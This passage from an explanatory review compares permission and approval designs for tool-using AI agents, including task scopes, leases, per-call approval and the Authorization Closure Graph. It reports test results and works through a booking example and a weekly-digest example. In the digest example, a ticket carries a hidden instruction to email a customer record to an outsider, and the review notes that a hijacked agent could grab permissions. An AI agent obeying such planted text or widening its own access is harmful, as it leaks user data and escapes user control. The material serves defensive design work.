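Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe ones. In a separate test, it covered all 3,813 harmless actions. When the team treated all four sources as a single trusted source, the checker accepted 94% of the events it should have refused (3,593 of 3,823).

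That is good evidence for keeping the sources separate, but it does little to settle the dispute over sessions, because the reported tests don't compare leases of different lengths. Replaying recorded events also doesn't show how often a working agent would finish its tasks. Zheng and colleagues leave for future work any tests against attackers who adapt to the system.

IntentCap's leases can't include a destination the user never authorized, so she has to approve any new one the agent turns out to need. In ToolFence, a reviewer can approve an unexpected step while the user is away. Li and colleagues let either the trusted host or an isolated language model approve such a step, and the agent must then request the call again.

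### What happens when the user changes her instructions?

Sometimes the user changes the task herself. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which earlier approvals should survive such a change. (These are not the Wang and colleagues who built ClawSentry.) The system it describes keeps a graph of the user's authorizations, facts from trusted sources, and what follows from them. An arrow from one item to another means that the second depends on the first, and every item has a version number.

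Suppose the user has asked an agent to book flights for two passengers, A and B, and then moves B's flight to Saturday. The user has set a limit of $100 for B's flight:

1. The software marks B's old date as invalid, along with everything that depends on it, such as the flight the agent had chosen.
2. A's booking remains authorized because it doesn't depend on B's date.
3. The agent finds a Saturday flight for B that costs $120.
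4. The software asks the user only whether to raise B's limit to $120. It checks the booking again before the agent makes it.

If Δ is the set of items that changed directly, the software re-examines

Δ ∪ { every item that depends on Δ, directly or indirectly }

When several approvals or facts are missing, it asks only for those that imply the rest. It still requires separate approval for a significant consequence. For instance, if the agent proposes to pay a $348 fare with a $500 nonrefundable certificate, the user must approve the loss of $152 as well as the booking.

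In the digest session, the user might say, "Send it to my deputy instead." Her approval to send it to the manager would lapse, along with any confirmation of the finished email, but the agent could keep reading tickets.

The researchers tested the method on 164 simulated airline and retail tasks with each of three models. It cut the number of runs with at least one unsafe change from 75 to 8, out of 492. Its completion rate matched or exceeded the unprotected agent's in five of the six combinations of model and task type.

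They also built a set of cases called ClosureBench, in which permissions or facts change just before an action. It gives the best available indication of what it costs to ask for everything again:

| Treatment of earlier approvals | Cases completed safely with up to 4 answers from the user | With up to 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using them, even if they are out of date | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Approve the whole action from scratch | 25.0% | 75.0% |
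| Cancel all of them after any change | 37.5% | 79.2% |
| Request every missing item, including those that follow from others | 69.4% | 91.7% |
| Authorization Closure Graph | 91.7% | 100% |

Starting again was safe, but the agent ran out of user answers before it could finish. Keeping old approvals led to unsafe actions in 702 cases. The researchers constructed these cases to make the differences visible, and the answers came from a fixed script, so the percentages don't predict results with real users. Developers also have to specify the dependencies for each tool. If they forget to specify that a price depends on a date, the old price limit could carry over to a booking the user never considered.

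### Four designs on the weekly digest

A longer version of the digest session shows how the designs differ. One ticket refers to an incident report in file storage, which the agent has to read to summarize the ticket properly. Another contains a hidden instruction to email a customer record to an outsider. After the agent sends the digest, the user asks it to close a duplicate ticket. The user's requests take four calls: search the tickets, open the report, send the digest and close the duplicate.

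| Design | What it exposes | What it blocks | What it asks of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed task scope | Every permission in the scope until the session ends | Customer records and the outside address. It also blocks the report and the closing of the ticket unless the scope included them from the start | Nothing during the session, but she has to start a new one if the scope is too narrow |
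| Fixed ceiling with leases | One step's permissions at a time, though a hijacked agent might obtain any others below the ceiling | Customer records, the outside address and anything else above the ceiling | Nothing if the ceiling covers the need, otherwise a new grant |
| New scope for each subtask | The current subtask's permissions | Customer records, the outside address and, until she agrees, the report | One question about the report. Her later message authorizes closing the duplicate |
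| Approval for each call | Whatever she approves, for one call | Only what she refuses | Four decisions, plus one for each call that the hidden instruction causes |

The first three rows assume that someone set the limits correctly, excluding customer records and allowing only the manager as a recipient. The table is based on the designs' rules, because none of these studies tested all four designs on the same tasks.

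CreepScope's measure of total excess gives a rough comparison of exposure. A fixed scope that covers all four calls has three unnecessary permissions at each of the four steps, for a total of 12. Setting a new scope for each subtask reduces the total to 2 if searching the tickets and opening the report count as one subtask. Leases that end with each step reduce it to zero, as does approval for each call.

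Approval for each call scores so well because the score is based on how long permissions last, not on whether the user should have granted them. The weak point of approval prompts is that users may grant permissions they shouldn't. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks a design prevents. By that standard, the evidence for all four designs is incomplete.

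PORTICO, IntentCap and Zhang and Zhang's model all let the scope change, but none lets the agent widen the outer limit on its own authority. They differ mainly in whether that limit covers a task or a session, and in how finely the scope varies within it. A new request can set a new limit because it comes from the user, not from anything the agent has read.

A fixed scope is probably enough for the original digest, which takes only two calls. Ending each permission after its step would remove just 2 units of excess, and it could stop the agent from going back for a missed ticket. Leases make more sense in a long session with several tasks, especially for permissions to send, delete or publish. An operator could keep harmless reading permissions open for the whole task and lease only the powerful ones, which would avoid some of the early closures that led PORTICO to complete less work.

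If the agent needs something above the ceiling and the user isn't there, it has to do without. In the digest session, it could send the summary with a note that it couldn't open the incident report. The user could authorize that one file the next morning.
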